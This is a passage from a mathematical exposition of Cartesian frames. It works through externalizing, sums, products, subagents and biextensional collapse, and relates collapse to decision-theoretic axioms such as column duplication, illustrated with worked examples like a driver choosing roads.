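| **café** | café for three | café for two |
| **pub** | pub for three | pub for two |

Now suppose they divide the decision. Mia chooses between home and out, which are pairs of options, and Tom chooses a rule that picks one option from each pair. Tom has four rules:

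| Tom's rule | Mia chooses home | Mia chooses out |
|---|---|---|
| **soup at home, café if out** | soup | café |
| **soup at home, pub if out** | soup | pub |
| **curry at home, café if out** | curry | café |
| **curry at home, pub if out** | curry | pub |

Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of split externalizing. Let P be a partition of a frame's options A into groups, and write A/P for the set of rules q that pick an option q(p) from each group p. Externalizing P gives a frame whose options are the rules q and whose states are the pairs (p, e), where the entry for q and (p, e) is the world q(p)·e. This is Tom's frame, which has four options and four states because Mia's choice is part of his environment. In Mia's frame, Tom's rule is part of the environment instead, so there are two options and eight states.

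To recombine the team, we take the pairs (q, p) as options and return to the original states. There are four rules and two groups, so the new frame has eight rows. Each original option occurs twice, because Tom's choice for the group that Mia rejects makes no difference. For example, the soup row occurs once with the café as the unused choice and once with the pub. Deleting the second copy of each row gives back the original frame, so the two frames are equivalent. They are not isomorphic, because one has four options and the other has eight.

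Garrabrant and colleagues prove the equivalence in general, using two morphisms that are the identity on states. One sends (q, p) to q(p), and the other sends each option a to some pair (q, p) with q(p) = a. Their composites in both orders are also the identity on states, so they are homotopic to the identity morphisms. The dinner example shows that the frames need not be isomorphic, so a footnote is wrong to say that the morphisms are bijective.

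In a finite frame, each option appears once for every way of choosing one member from each of the other groups. For example, three pairs give eight rules and 24 rows, so each of the six original options appears four times. The footnote is therefore correct only when there is a single group or every group has one member. The error does not affect the result that the proof supports, which requires only equivalence.

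### Sums and products

In the sum C⊕D, the agent chooses between the frames C and D. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), where A and B are disjoint, after relabelling if necessary. In the state (e, f), an option a from A gives a·e, and an option b from B gives b⋆f.

The product C&D lets the environment choose the frame instead. Its options are the pairs (a, b), and its states are the disjoint union of E and F. The pair (a, b) gives a·e when the state is e from E, and b⋆f when it is f from F. Exchanging rows and columns turns a sum into a product, so C&D = (C*⊕D*)*.

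To show that sums respect equivalence, suppose the morphisms (g, h) from C to C′ and (j, k) from C′ to C make C and C′ equivalent. We extend (g, h) to a morphism from C⊕D to C′⊕D that sends each option a of C to g(a), each option b of D to itself, and each state (e′, f) of C′⊕D to (h(e′), f). For an option a, the morphism equation holds because it holds for (g, h). For an option b, both sides equal b⋆f. We extend (j, k) in the same way.

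The round trip from C⊕D fixes the options of D and sends each option a of C to j(g(a)), which has the same row as a in C and therefore in the sum. This round trip is therefore homotopic to the identity, and so is the other one. We can then replace D by an equivalent frame in the same way.

Duals respect equivalence because duplicate rows become duplicate columns and vice versa. The result for products follows from those for sums and duals.

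Adding a frame to itself is different from repeating its options. Take R, the frame of the person watching matching pennies, with its single row (w₀ w₁). If we write the row twice, the two copies collapse back to one. The sum R⊕R, on the other hand, is

| R⊕R | different, different | different, same | same, different | same, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **watch first table** | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
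| **watch second table** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

This table has no duplicate rows or columns. If an agent watches one of two games and the world records only that game's result, her choice of game determines the world whenever the results differ. Repeating a row adds no environment states, but the sum has a state for every combination of results.

The table is consistent with the proof above, since repeating R's row before adding gives four rows that collapse to these two. The product R&R gives a different result because the environment now picks the table. The watcher's only option is to watch, and its four outcomes are w₀, w₁, w₀ and w₁, so R&R is equivalent to R.

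The sum of two frames can have duplicates even when neither frame does. If both frames have states, an option of C and an option of D have the same row in C⊕D exactly when there is one world that both give in every state. In the handshake frame H, holding back always gives w₀, so H⊕H has two copies of that row and its collapse has three options rather than four.

### A correction on control

A set of worlds is controllable if the agent can ensure both the set and its complement. Equivalent frames have the same controllable sets because they have the same ensurable sets. Garrabrant also proves that the agent of a product can ensure exactly the sets that both original agents can ensure, and the same holds for control.

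For sums, Garrabrant originally claimed that a set is controllable exactly when it is controllable in at least one of the two frames, leaving aside the frame null. Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments. Up to the order of rows and columns, it consists of the handshake frame and its version with the worlds exchanged, which we read as a room with two lamps:

| Handshake | | | | Lamps | | |
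|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **hold back** | w₀ | w₀ | | **switch on** | w₁ | w₁ |
| **offer** | w₀ | w₁ | | **leave off** | w₁ | w₀ |

The agent can ensure {w₀} but not {w₁} in the first frame, and the reverse in the second. Neither agent controls anything. But an agent who can choose between the two frames can ensure either world, so she controls which one occurs.

The rule for ensurable sets does not carry over to controllable sets, because the two guarantees that control requires may come from different frames. Garrabrant withdrew the claim that it does, and blamed the practice of marking proofs "Trivial". He said that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurable sets, and that controllable sets came much later.

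### Two agents acting together

In a sum, the agent plays in only one of the frames, whereas in the tensor product C⊗D, a team makes both agents' choices at once. The team's options are the pairs (a, b), and the states are the morphisms (g, h) from C to D*. The function g gives the state that D's agent faces for each choice by C's agent, and h gives the state that C's agent faces for each choice by D's agent. The resulting world is b⋆g(a), which equals a·h(b) by the morphism equation.

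Tensor products also respect equivalence. Replacing a or b with a duplicate does not change the row of (a, b), and homotopic morphisms give identical columns. We can therefore merge the rows according to the classes of a and b, and the columns of homotopic morphisms. These classes of morphisms correspond one-to-one to the morphisms between the collapses, so the result is Ĉ⊗D̂, up to relabeling.

For the matching frame M, the tensor product M⊗M has four options and two states. The rows for (heads, heads) and (tails, tails) are identical, as are the rows for the two mixed pairs, so collapsing M⊗M gives M again. Two people who each hold a coin act together like one person with one coin, because their choices affect the outcome only through whether the coins agree.

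### Subagents

Garrabrant and colleagues use morphisms to define relations like the one between Tom and a team he is part of. A frame C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if for every state e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a state f of D with h(f) = e. They call this the covering definition because the states of D cover all the states of C.

Tom's frame has two morphisms to the team's, one for each choice Mia can make. The morphism for home sends each rule to the dish it picks for home, and sends "friend comes" to the state in which Mia chooses home and the friend comes. Each morphism covers two of Tom's four states, and together they cover all four. So a morphism represents what the rest of the team does, and f represents what happens outside the team.

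Having one morphism whose backward function reaches every state of C is a stronger condition than the definition of a subagent, though Garrabrant and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Tom is a subagent of the team, but his frame has four states and the team's has two, so no single backward function can reach all four.

The stronger condition would not respect equivalence, because each morphism from the night light's frame N to its collapse N̂ reaches only one of the two skies. The covering definition lets us use a different morphism for each sky, so N is still a subagent of N̂.

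Equivalent frames are always subagents of each other. Suppose (g, h) from C to D and (j, k) from D to C make them equivalent, and let e be a state of C. Let f = k(e), which is a state of D. Then h(f) is either e or a duplicate of e, so we can set h(f) = e without changing any world. The pair (g, h) is still a morphism, and it now covers e.

The relation is also transitive. If a morphism from C to D sends f back to e, and one from D to a third frame sends x back to f, then their composite sends x back to e. So if C ◁ D, and C′ and D′ are equivalent to C and D, then

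C′ ◁ C ◁ D ◁ D′,

and C′ ◁ D′. We can therefore decide whether one frame is a subagent of another by looking only at their collapses.

Garrabrant and colleagues define two kinds of subagent and use equivalence in both definitions. C is an additive subagent of D if C is equivalent to a frame (X, Z) and D to a frame (Y, Z), where X is a subset of Y and the two tables agree on X. The driver who knows two roads is an additive subagent of the one who knows three. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a table of worlds for triples (x, y, z) such that C is equivalent to (X, Y × Z) and D to (X × Y, Z). Here X contains one team member's choices and Y contains those of the rest of the team.

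Tom's case shows why the second definition needs equivalence. If it required isomorphism, X would have to contain his four rules. The team has four options, so Y could have only one element. Since the team has two states, Tom's frame would then have two states, but it has four. He would be a member of the eight-row team but not of the original one, although the teams differ only in that some rows occur twice in the larger one.

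Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of D. D's agent first gives up some options, and C's agent is then one member of the team that makes up the restricted agent.

### Subagents of each other

Two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. Let W = {x, y}, and compare the column ⊥ with a frame T that has a row for every combination of x and y:

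| ⊥ | only state |
|---|---|
| **x** | x |
| **y** | y |

| T | clear | cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| **xx** | x | x |
| **xy** | x | y |
| **yx** | y | x |
| **yy** | y | y |

If x means that a lamp is on and y means that it is off, ⊥ is a plain switch. T is a lamp with a sensor that one can set in advance for each kind of sky.

The following morphism shows that ⊥ ◁ T. It sends option x to row xx, option y to row yy, and both skies to the only state of ⊥. The morphism equation holds because both rows are constant, and the morphism covers that state.

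To show that T ◁ ⊥, we use one morphism for each sky. The morphism for "clear" sends each row of T to its first entry and the only state of ⊥ to "clear". The morphism for "cloudy" sends each row to its second entry and the only state of ⊥ to "cloudy". Together they cover both states of T.

Neither T nor ⊥ has duplicates, and T has four options while ⊥ has two, so the frames are not equivalent. Two frames can therefore be subagents of each other without representing the same split between agent and environment.

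If T's agent promises to use only xx and yy, the sky no longer makes a difference, and her frame collapses to ⊥. So ⊥ is an additive subagent of T. If T's agent instead forms a team with the sky, the team has eight options and one state. Four of the options give x and four give y, so this frame also collapses to ⊥, which makes T a multiplicative subagent of ⊥. Both changes lead from T to ⊥, but only the promise makes the agent smaller.

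At least for finite frames, two frames that are additive subagents of each other are biextensionally equivalent. If C is an additive subagent of D, then D has at least as many distinct rows as C. If D is also an additive subagent of C, the numbers are equal, so D's additional options only repeat rows that C already has.

### Committing to some of the options

Garrabrant and colleagues use "committing" to mean giving up options. Given a subset B of the options, one version of committing keeps only B, and another removes B. They remark in passing that committing and externalizing, like the corresponding operations on states, are well-defined up to equivalence. But equivalent frames may have different options, so we first have to specify which subset of the other frame's options corresponds to B.

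For the version that keeps B, any equivalence will do. Let (g, h) from C to D and (j, k) from D to C make the frames equivalent, and keep g(B) in D, the set of options to which g sends members of B. The pair (g, h) is still a morphism between the smaller frames. For the way back, we send each option in g(B) to some b in B that g maps to it, and use k for the states. This is a morphism because

g(b)⋆k(e) = b·h(k(e)) = b·e.

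The round trip from the smaller version of D fixes every option. The round trip from the smaller version of C sends b to a member of B with the same image under g, so by the equation above, b and that member have the same row. The smaller frames are therefore equivalent.

The version that removes B can fail to respect the equivalence. Suppose the agent who can carry her umbrella in either hand promises not to use her left. She can still use her right, so her frame still collapses to the umbrella frame. The equivalence maps the left hand to the option u. If we remove u from the umbrella frame, only n is left, and the agent can no longer ensure that she has an umbrella. To avoid this, B has to contain either all copies of a row or none of them.

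Externalizing has the same problem with partitions that separate duplicates. If we group the left hand with n and leave the right hand by itself, there are two rules, one for each option in the first group:

| | first group, rain | first group, sun | right hand, rain | right hand, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **left hand** | ur | us | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | ur | us |

This frame has two options and four states, with no duplicates. No partition of the umbrella frame's options gives a frame equivalent to this one. Putting u and n in one group gives back the umbrella frame, and separating them gives a frame with only one option.

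Garrabrant's original sequence avoids these problems by defining the operations through worlds. To commit to a set S of worlds, the agent keeps only the options whose rows lie entirely inside S. Duplicates have the same row, so she keeps all of them or none. An equivalence (g, h) also preserves whether an option's row lies inside S. If the row of a lies inside S, so does the row of g(a), as with any morphism. If a·e lies outside S, so does g(a)⋆k(e), because it is the same world. Equivalent frames therefore stay equivalent whether these options are kept or removed in both.

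Externalizing starts with a partition of the worlds. Two options belong to the same group if, in every state, they lead to worlds in the same part. Duplicate options are therefore always in the same group. In the dinner example, separating the worlds where dinner is at home from those where it is out gives the two pairs of options.

Defining externalizing this way also gives meaning to a claim by Garrabrant and colleagues that externalizing the same partition twice has no further effect. We cannot externalize a partition of options twice, because the first time replaces Tom's original options, which were meals, with rules. When we externalize a partition of worlds a second time, all of Tom's rules agree on whether dinner is at home once Mia has chosen, so they form a single group and only the labels change.

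Sets of worlds cannot express every commitment. The driver with three roads can give up the country road by committing to {1, 5, 7}. She cannot keep only the seaside road by committing to a set, because any set that contains its worlds 1, 5 and 7 also contains the highway's row. She can do it by removing the options whose rows lie inside {5, 6}. But in the matching frame, both rows contain both worlds, so neither method can keep heads without tails or tails without heads.

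To commit to heads, the agent has to name a particular row, and we have to carry that row across the equivalence. The result may depend on which equivalence we use, since the identity on M carries heads to heads and the double swap carries it to tails. But the two smaller frames that result have rows (w₁ w₀) and (w₀ w₁), which differ only in the order of their columns.

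## What collapse discards, shown on a repeated weather state

Collapse discards the number of copies of each row and column, which matters to anyone who chooses by counting them. If we read the driver's ratings of the two roads as utilities, the seaside road gives her 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway always gives her 5. If she knows nothing about the weather, she might give each column equal weight. The seaside road then averages (1 + 5 + 7)/3, or about 4.33, which is less than the highway's 5.

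Now suppose she distinguishes calm, breezy and windy sunny days, although the wind makes no difference to either road:

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny, calm | sunny, breezy | sunny, windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The seaside road now has the best average, 27/5 = 5.4. Merging the three sunny columns gives back the first table, so the two frames are equivalent, yet the equal-weight rule selects a different option in each.

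The seaside road is 4 points worse than the highway in each rainy column and 2 points better in each sunny column. It therefore wins exactly when there are more than twice as many sunny columns as rainy ones, and the roads tie when there are two sunny columns and one rainy one. In general, if each of two options is better than the other in some column, we can make either one win by repeating a column where it is better. The equal-weight rule ranks the same option strictly higher in every equivalent finite frame only when that option is at least as good in every column and better in some column.

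Choosing the option with the best worst case does respect the equivalence. The worst outcomes are 1 for the seaside road and 5 for the highway, however many sunny columns there are. More generally, as we saw with commitments, an equivalence sends each option to one whose row lies inside the same sets of worlds, so the two rows contain the same worlds. Any rule that depends only on the set of worlds in each option's row therefore gives the same result for equivalent frames.

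### Column duplication in decision theory

Decision theorists stated this property as an axiom long before Cartesian frames were introduced. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that in 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz characterised a rule for choosing without probabilities, using axioms that he credited to Herman Chernoff. In the same year, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared several such rules by their axioms. A game against nature is a decision in which the environment has no aims of its own. The version published in 1954 includes an axiom that Milnor called "column duplication", which states that repeating a column does not change how the options rank.

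Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, considers this the axiom that best captures complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the weather has no reason to give sun more weight after dividing it into three kinds.

The axiom separates the well-known rules as follows:

| Rule | How it ranks options | Effect of repeating a column |
|---|---|---|
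| **equal weights** | by average outcome | can reverse the ranking |
| **best worst case** | by worst outcome | none |
| **Hurwicz's rule** | by a fixed weighted average of worst and best outcomes | none |
| **minimax regret** | by largest regret, the lowest being best | none |
| **leximin** | by worst outcome, then second worst, and so on | can break a tie |

For the driver, Hurwicz's rule favours the seaside road when the weight on the best outcome is more than 2/3. Minimax regret favours the highway. The regret in a cell is the gap between its entry and the best entry in its column, and the largest regret is 4 for the seaside road, in rain, and 2 for the highway, in sun. Copying a column only repeats existing regrets, so the largest ones stay the same. Leximin's ranking can change when a column is copied, because leximin counts how often each outcome occurs. It ranks the rows (1 7) and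 (7 1) as equal, but repeating the second column turns them into (1 7 7) and (7 1 1), and the first then ranks higher because its second-worst outcome is better.

Repeated rows cause no problems for any of these rules, because a copy of an option gets the same score as the original and does not change any other option's score.

Maskin reports two theorems in which Milnor characterises Hurwicz's rule and the best-worst-case rule by lists of axioms that include column duplication. Milnor's list for the equal-weight rule replaces column duplication with the requirement that adding a constant to a column should not change the ranking. Suppose the driver gets 10 extra points whenever it rains, whichever road she takes. Both averages rise by the same amount, so the equal-weight rule ranks the roads as before. But the rows become (11 5 7) and (15 5 5), both with a worst outcome of 5, so the best-worst-case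 rule no longer ranks the highway higher.

The duplication axiom in *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) relates a table with states Ω to a larger table with the same options and states Ω′. It uses a surjective function from Ω′ to Ω that sends each new column to an old column equal to it. Together with the identity on options, this function is a morphism from the smaller table to the larger one. The function must be surjective because otherwise the larger table could repeat the sunny column and leave out rain. The paper uses this axiom and eight others to characterise the best-worst-case rule, even for infinite sets of options and states.

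### The price of ignoring copies

Respecting repeated columns has a cost, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, makes precise. We can follow his proof with the driver's best and worst ratings. Take two roads with rows (1 7) and (7 1). Exchanging the columns turns each row into the other, so a driver who has no reason to think either state more probable should rank them equally. Repeat the second column:

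| | first state | second state | copy of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **road 1** | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| **road 2** | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| **road 3** | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Roads 1 and 2 still rank equally by column duplication. The new option, road 3, has the same row as road 1 with the first and last entries swapped, so it ranks equally with road 1. If adding an option does not change how the others compare, and equal ranking is transitive, then roads 2 and 3 also rank equally. But road 3 is as good as road 2 in two columns and better in the middle one.

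So no rule can satisfy all of column duplication, this symmetry between states, transitivity, independence from added options, and a preference for options that are never worse and sometimes better. The best-worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule violate the last condition. Minimax regret violates both that condition and independence. If a mountain road rated (0 0 10) becomes available, the highway's largest regret rises from 2 to 5, while the seaside road's stays at 4. The seaside road then ranks above the highway, although the driver would not take the mountain road under this rule.

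The same comparison shows that the surviving rules can use very little information. Suppose we require only that an option rank at least as high as another if it is never worse. The rows (1 1 7) and (1 7 7) rank equally by the argument above. The seaside road's row (1 5 7) lies between them, so it ranks equally with both, and its rating under cloud makes no difference. Maskin credits Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz with the general theorem that, under such axioms, only an option's best and worst outcomes affect its ranking.

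Gustafsson concludes that we should give up column duplication, and that sensitivity to how we divide states is no special fault of the equal-weight rule. This is compatible with the equivalence of frames, which doesn't specify how to choose. The conflict arises when we treat all states symmetrically but also want to ignore how many there are.

### Adding up probabilities

We can avoid the conflict by giving each state a probability instead of relying on the number of columns. Let C have finitely many states, let p(e) be the probability of state e, and let u(w) be the utility of world w. When we collapse C, we give each class of duplicate states the sum of its members' probabilities, which we write p̂(ê). Then

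Σ p(e) u(a·e) = Σ p̂(ê) u(â•ê),

where the first sum runs over states and the second over classes. The two sides are equal because a·e is the same world for every e in a class.

If each of the driver's five columns has probability 1/5, her collapsed table therefore has probabilities of 1/5 for rain, 1/5 for cloud and 3/5 for sun. The seaside road's expected utility is 1/5 + 5/5 + 21/5 = 5.4, as before. Neither road's expected utility depends on how the 3/5 is divided among the three kinds of sunny day.

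Gustafsson's proof no longer applies either. If the first state has probability 1/2 and we split the second into two states of probability 1/4 each, we can't exchange the first state with one of the copies. Road 1 has an expected utility of 4 and road 3 has 5.5, so we have no reason to rank them equally.

### What a morphism must then preserve

Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability to later work. They write that it would be useful to know how a probability measure on environment states interacts with the rest of the theory, and they expect utility to be easier to add. We can work out the basic condition for finite frames here.

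Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D, with probabilities p on C's states and q on D's. The function h sends D's states to C's, so q induces a probability distribution on C's states. The most obvious condition is that, for every state e of C, the states f of D with h(f) = e have total probability p(e).

This is too strict, because it excludes the morphisms that make a frame equivalent to its collapse. A morphism from the five-column frame to the three-column one sends the single sunny state to one of the three kinds of sunny state, say calm. Calm days then get probability 3/5 instead of 1/5, and breezy and windy days get probability 0. We should therefore require only that, for each class of duplicate states in C, the states of D that h sends into the class have the same total probability as the class.

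Under this condition, copying an option preserves its expected utility:

Σ q(f) u(g(a)⋆f) = Σ q(f) u(a·h(f)) = Σ p(e) u(a·e).

The first equality is the morphism equation. The second holds because the totals agree on each class and a·e depends only on the class of e. Both equalities hold for every u, so the options a and g(a) also give each world the same probability.

Composition preserves the condition because the backward function of a morphism sends duplicates to duplicates, and so class totals to class totals. If one of two homotopic morphisms satisfies the condition, so does the other, because their backward functions differ only in which duplicates they reach. Two frames with probabilities are then equivalent exactly when some isomorphism between their collapses also matches the probabilities of the classes.

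The condition now rules out many uninformative morphisms. The one that sends both of the driver's roads to the highway and all weather to cloudy meets the condition only if clouds are certain, as does the morphism that made the driver who is safe from rain no stronger than the one who is not. The morphism in the expected direction, which deletes rain, meets it only if rain has probability zero. So if both rain and sun have positive probability in the original frame, neither driver can copy the other while preserving probabilities.

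One could go further and give every cell a probability, which would also describe how often the agent takes each option. Suppose we require that, for every option b of D and state e of C, the cells (a, e) with g(a) = b have the same total probability as the cells (b, f) with h(f) = e. Summing over e shows that D's agent must take b exactly as often as C's agent takes the options sent to b, so a morphism would now compare what agents do instead of what they can do. For the inclusion of the driver's old frame in her new one, the requirement means that she never takes the country road.

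### Counting options and choosing at random

Copies of rows raise the same problem if we measure an agent's freedom by simply counting her options. The agent who can carry her umbrella in either hand has three options before collapse and two after. For Mia and Tom's recombined team, collapse reduces the number from eight to four.

Counting distinct rows fixes this, since equivalent frames have the same number of them. But a tiny difference between worlds can change the count, because collapse depends on whether worlds are identical, not on how close they are. If a second seaside road has the row (1 5 7), the count stays the same, but if it has the row (1 5 6.99), the count goes up by one.

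Copies also affect random choice. An agent who picks evenly among "left hand", "right hand" and "no umbrella" carries an umbrella with probability 2/3, but one who picks evenly between the two distinct rows carries it with probability 1/2. Adding up the probabilities within each class again corrects this, giving the umbrella row 2/3.

A morphism needs no further condition for this. If C's agent picks a with probability r(a), D's agent can pick a with the same probabilities and then take g(a). Each world is then as probable in D as in C, provided the state probabilities match as above and the states are independent of the agent's random choice.

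### Rows that are mixtures of other rows

Suppose we give the driver a third option with utilities halfway between those of her two roads:

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **halfway** | 3 | 5 | 6 |

These are the expected utilities of tossing a fair coin between the roads. Some reductions in game theory delete such a row, because players can randomise anyway. Collapse keeps it because no other row is identical to it.

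An expected-utility maximiser loses nothing when the row is deleted, because an average of two values never exceeds both, but an agent who judges options by their worst case can be worse off. Suppose a match in the matching game is worth 1 and a mismatch 0. Heads and tails both have a worst case of 0, but a third option with row (½ ½) has a worst case of ½. If we delete that option and don't allow the agent to randomise, she loses her best option.

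Mixtures also make sense only when the entries are numbers. There is no world halfway between "umbrella and rain" and "no umbrella and rain". A frame over worlds has to include the result of the coin toss in the environment state. For the driver, this doubles the columns from three to six:

| | rainy, heads | rainy, tails | cloudy, heads | cloudy, tails | sunny, heads | sunny, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
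| **seaside** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **toss: seaside if heads** | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Collapse merges the two cloudy columns and keeps all three rows. The worst case of tossing the coin is now 1 rather than 3, because this table lists what happens after the coin lands.

### When the number of copies means something

One can object that copies are sometimes evidence. Suppose an agent can bet that two dice will add up to 7, or that they will add up to 12, and the worlds record only whether she wins. There are 36 columns, one for each result of the two dice. Betting on 7 wins in six of them and betting on 12 wins in one. The collapse has three columns:

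| | sum is 7 | sum is 12 | any other sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **bet on 7** | win | lose | lose |
| **bet on 12** | lose | win | lose |

Swapping the two rows with each other and the first two columns with each other leaves this table unchanged, so no rule that uses only the collapsed table can rank betting on 7 above the other bet. With fair dice, though, betting on 7 is six times as likely to win.

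The reply is the same as for the umbrella-carrier's two hands, that any difference that matters belongs in the worlds. If the worlds also record what each die shows, all 36 columns are distinct, and the collapse keeps them. This answers the objection in the sense that nothing is lost. But an agent who now counts distinct columns gets an answer that depends on how much the worlds record:

| What the worlds record besides winning | Distinct columns | Columns in which 7 wins | Columns in which 12 wins |
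|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| the sum | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| the two numbers, but not which die shows which | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| what each die shows | 36 | 6 | 1 |

Only the last row gives the right odds for fair dice, and if the dice are loaded, every row may be wrong. A world can specify which result occurred but not how likely it was, so adding detail to the worlds does not supply the probabilities.

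Counting distinct columns also makes the choice depend on options the agent would never take. In the driver's five-column frame, collapsing first and then averaging favours the highway, 5 to 4.33. If we add a dirt track rated (0 0 1 2 3), which is worse than both roads in every column, the three sunny columns have different entries and no longer merge. The average then covers all five columns, and the seaside road wins with 5.4.

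To avoid this, Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option, available or not, has different outcomes in them. The dirt track then makes no difference, because it was possible all along. But he notes that almost any division of a state would probably produce distinct states, since some possible act would have different outcomes in the parts. A bet on the wind separates calm sunny days from breezy ones, and further bets can divide those again, so the number of states would grow enormously.

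Adding up the probabilities within a class also discards how they were divided. Suppose the driver can later take a boat trip that she rates 20 on a calm sunny day and 0 otherwise. If each kind of sunny day has probability 1/5, the trip has an expected utility of 4 and she should take the seaside road. If every sunny day is calm, the trip has an expected utility of 12 and she should go by boat. The collapse and its probabilities are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart she has to keep the original frame or record the wind in the worlds from the start.

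The reply works best when copies differ in some identifiable way that could matter. For example, a second hand is useful as a spare, but collapsing the umbrella-carrier's frame hides this. Adding a state in which it rains and her left hand is injured stops the two rows from merging, because "left hand" then yields nr and "right hand" yields ur. This works only if the modeller thinks of the injury before collapsing the frame. Labelling every world with its option and state would remove that requirement but defeat the purpose of the equivalence.
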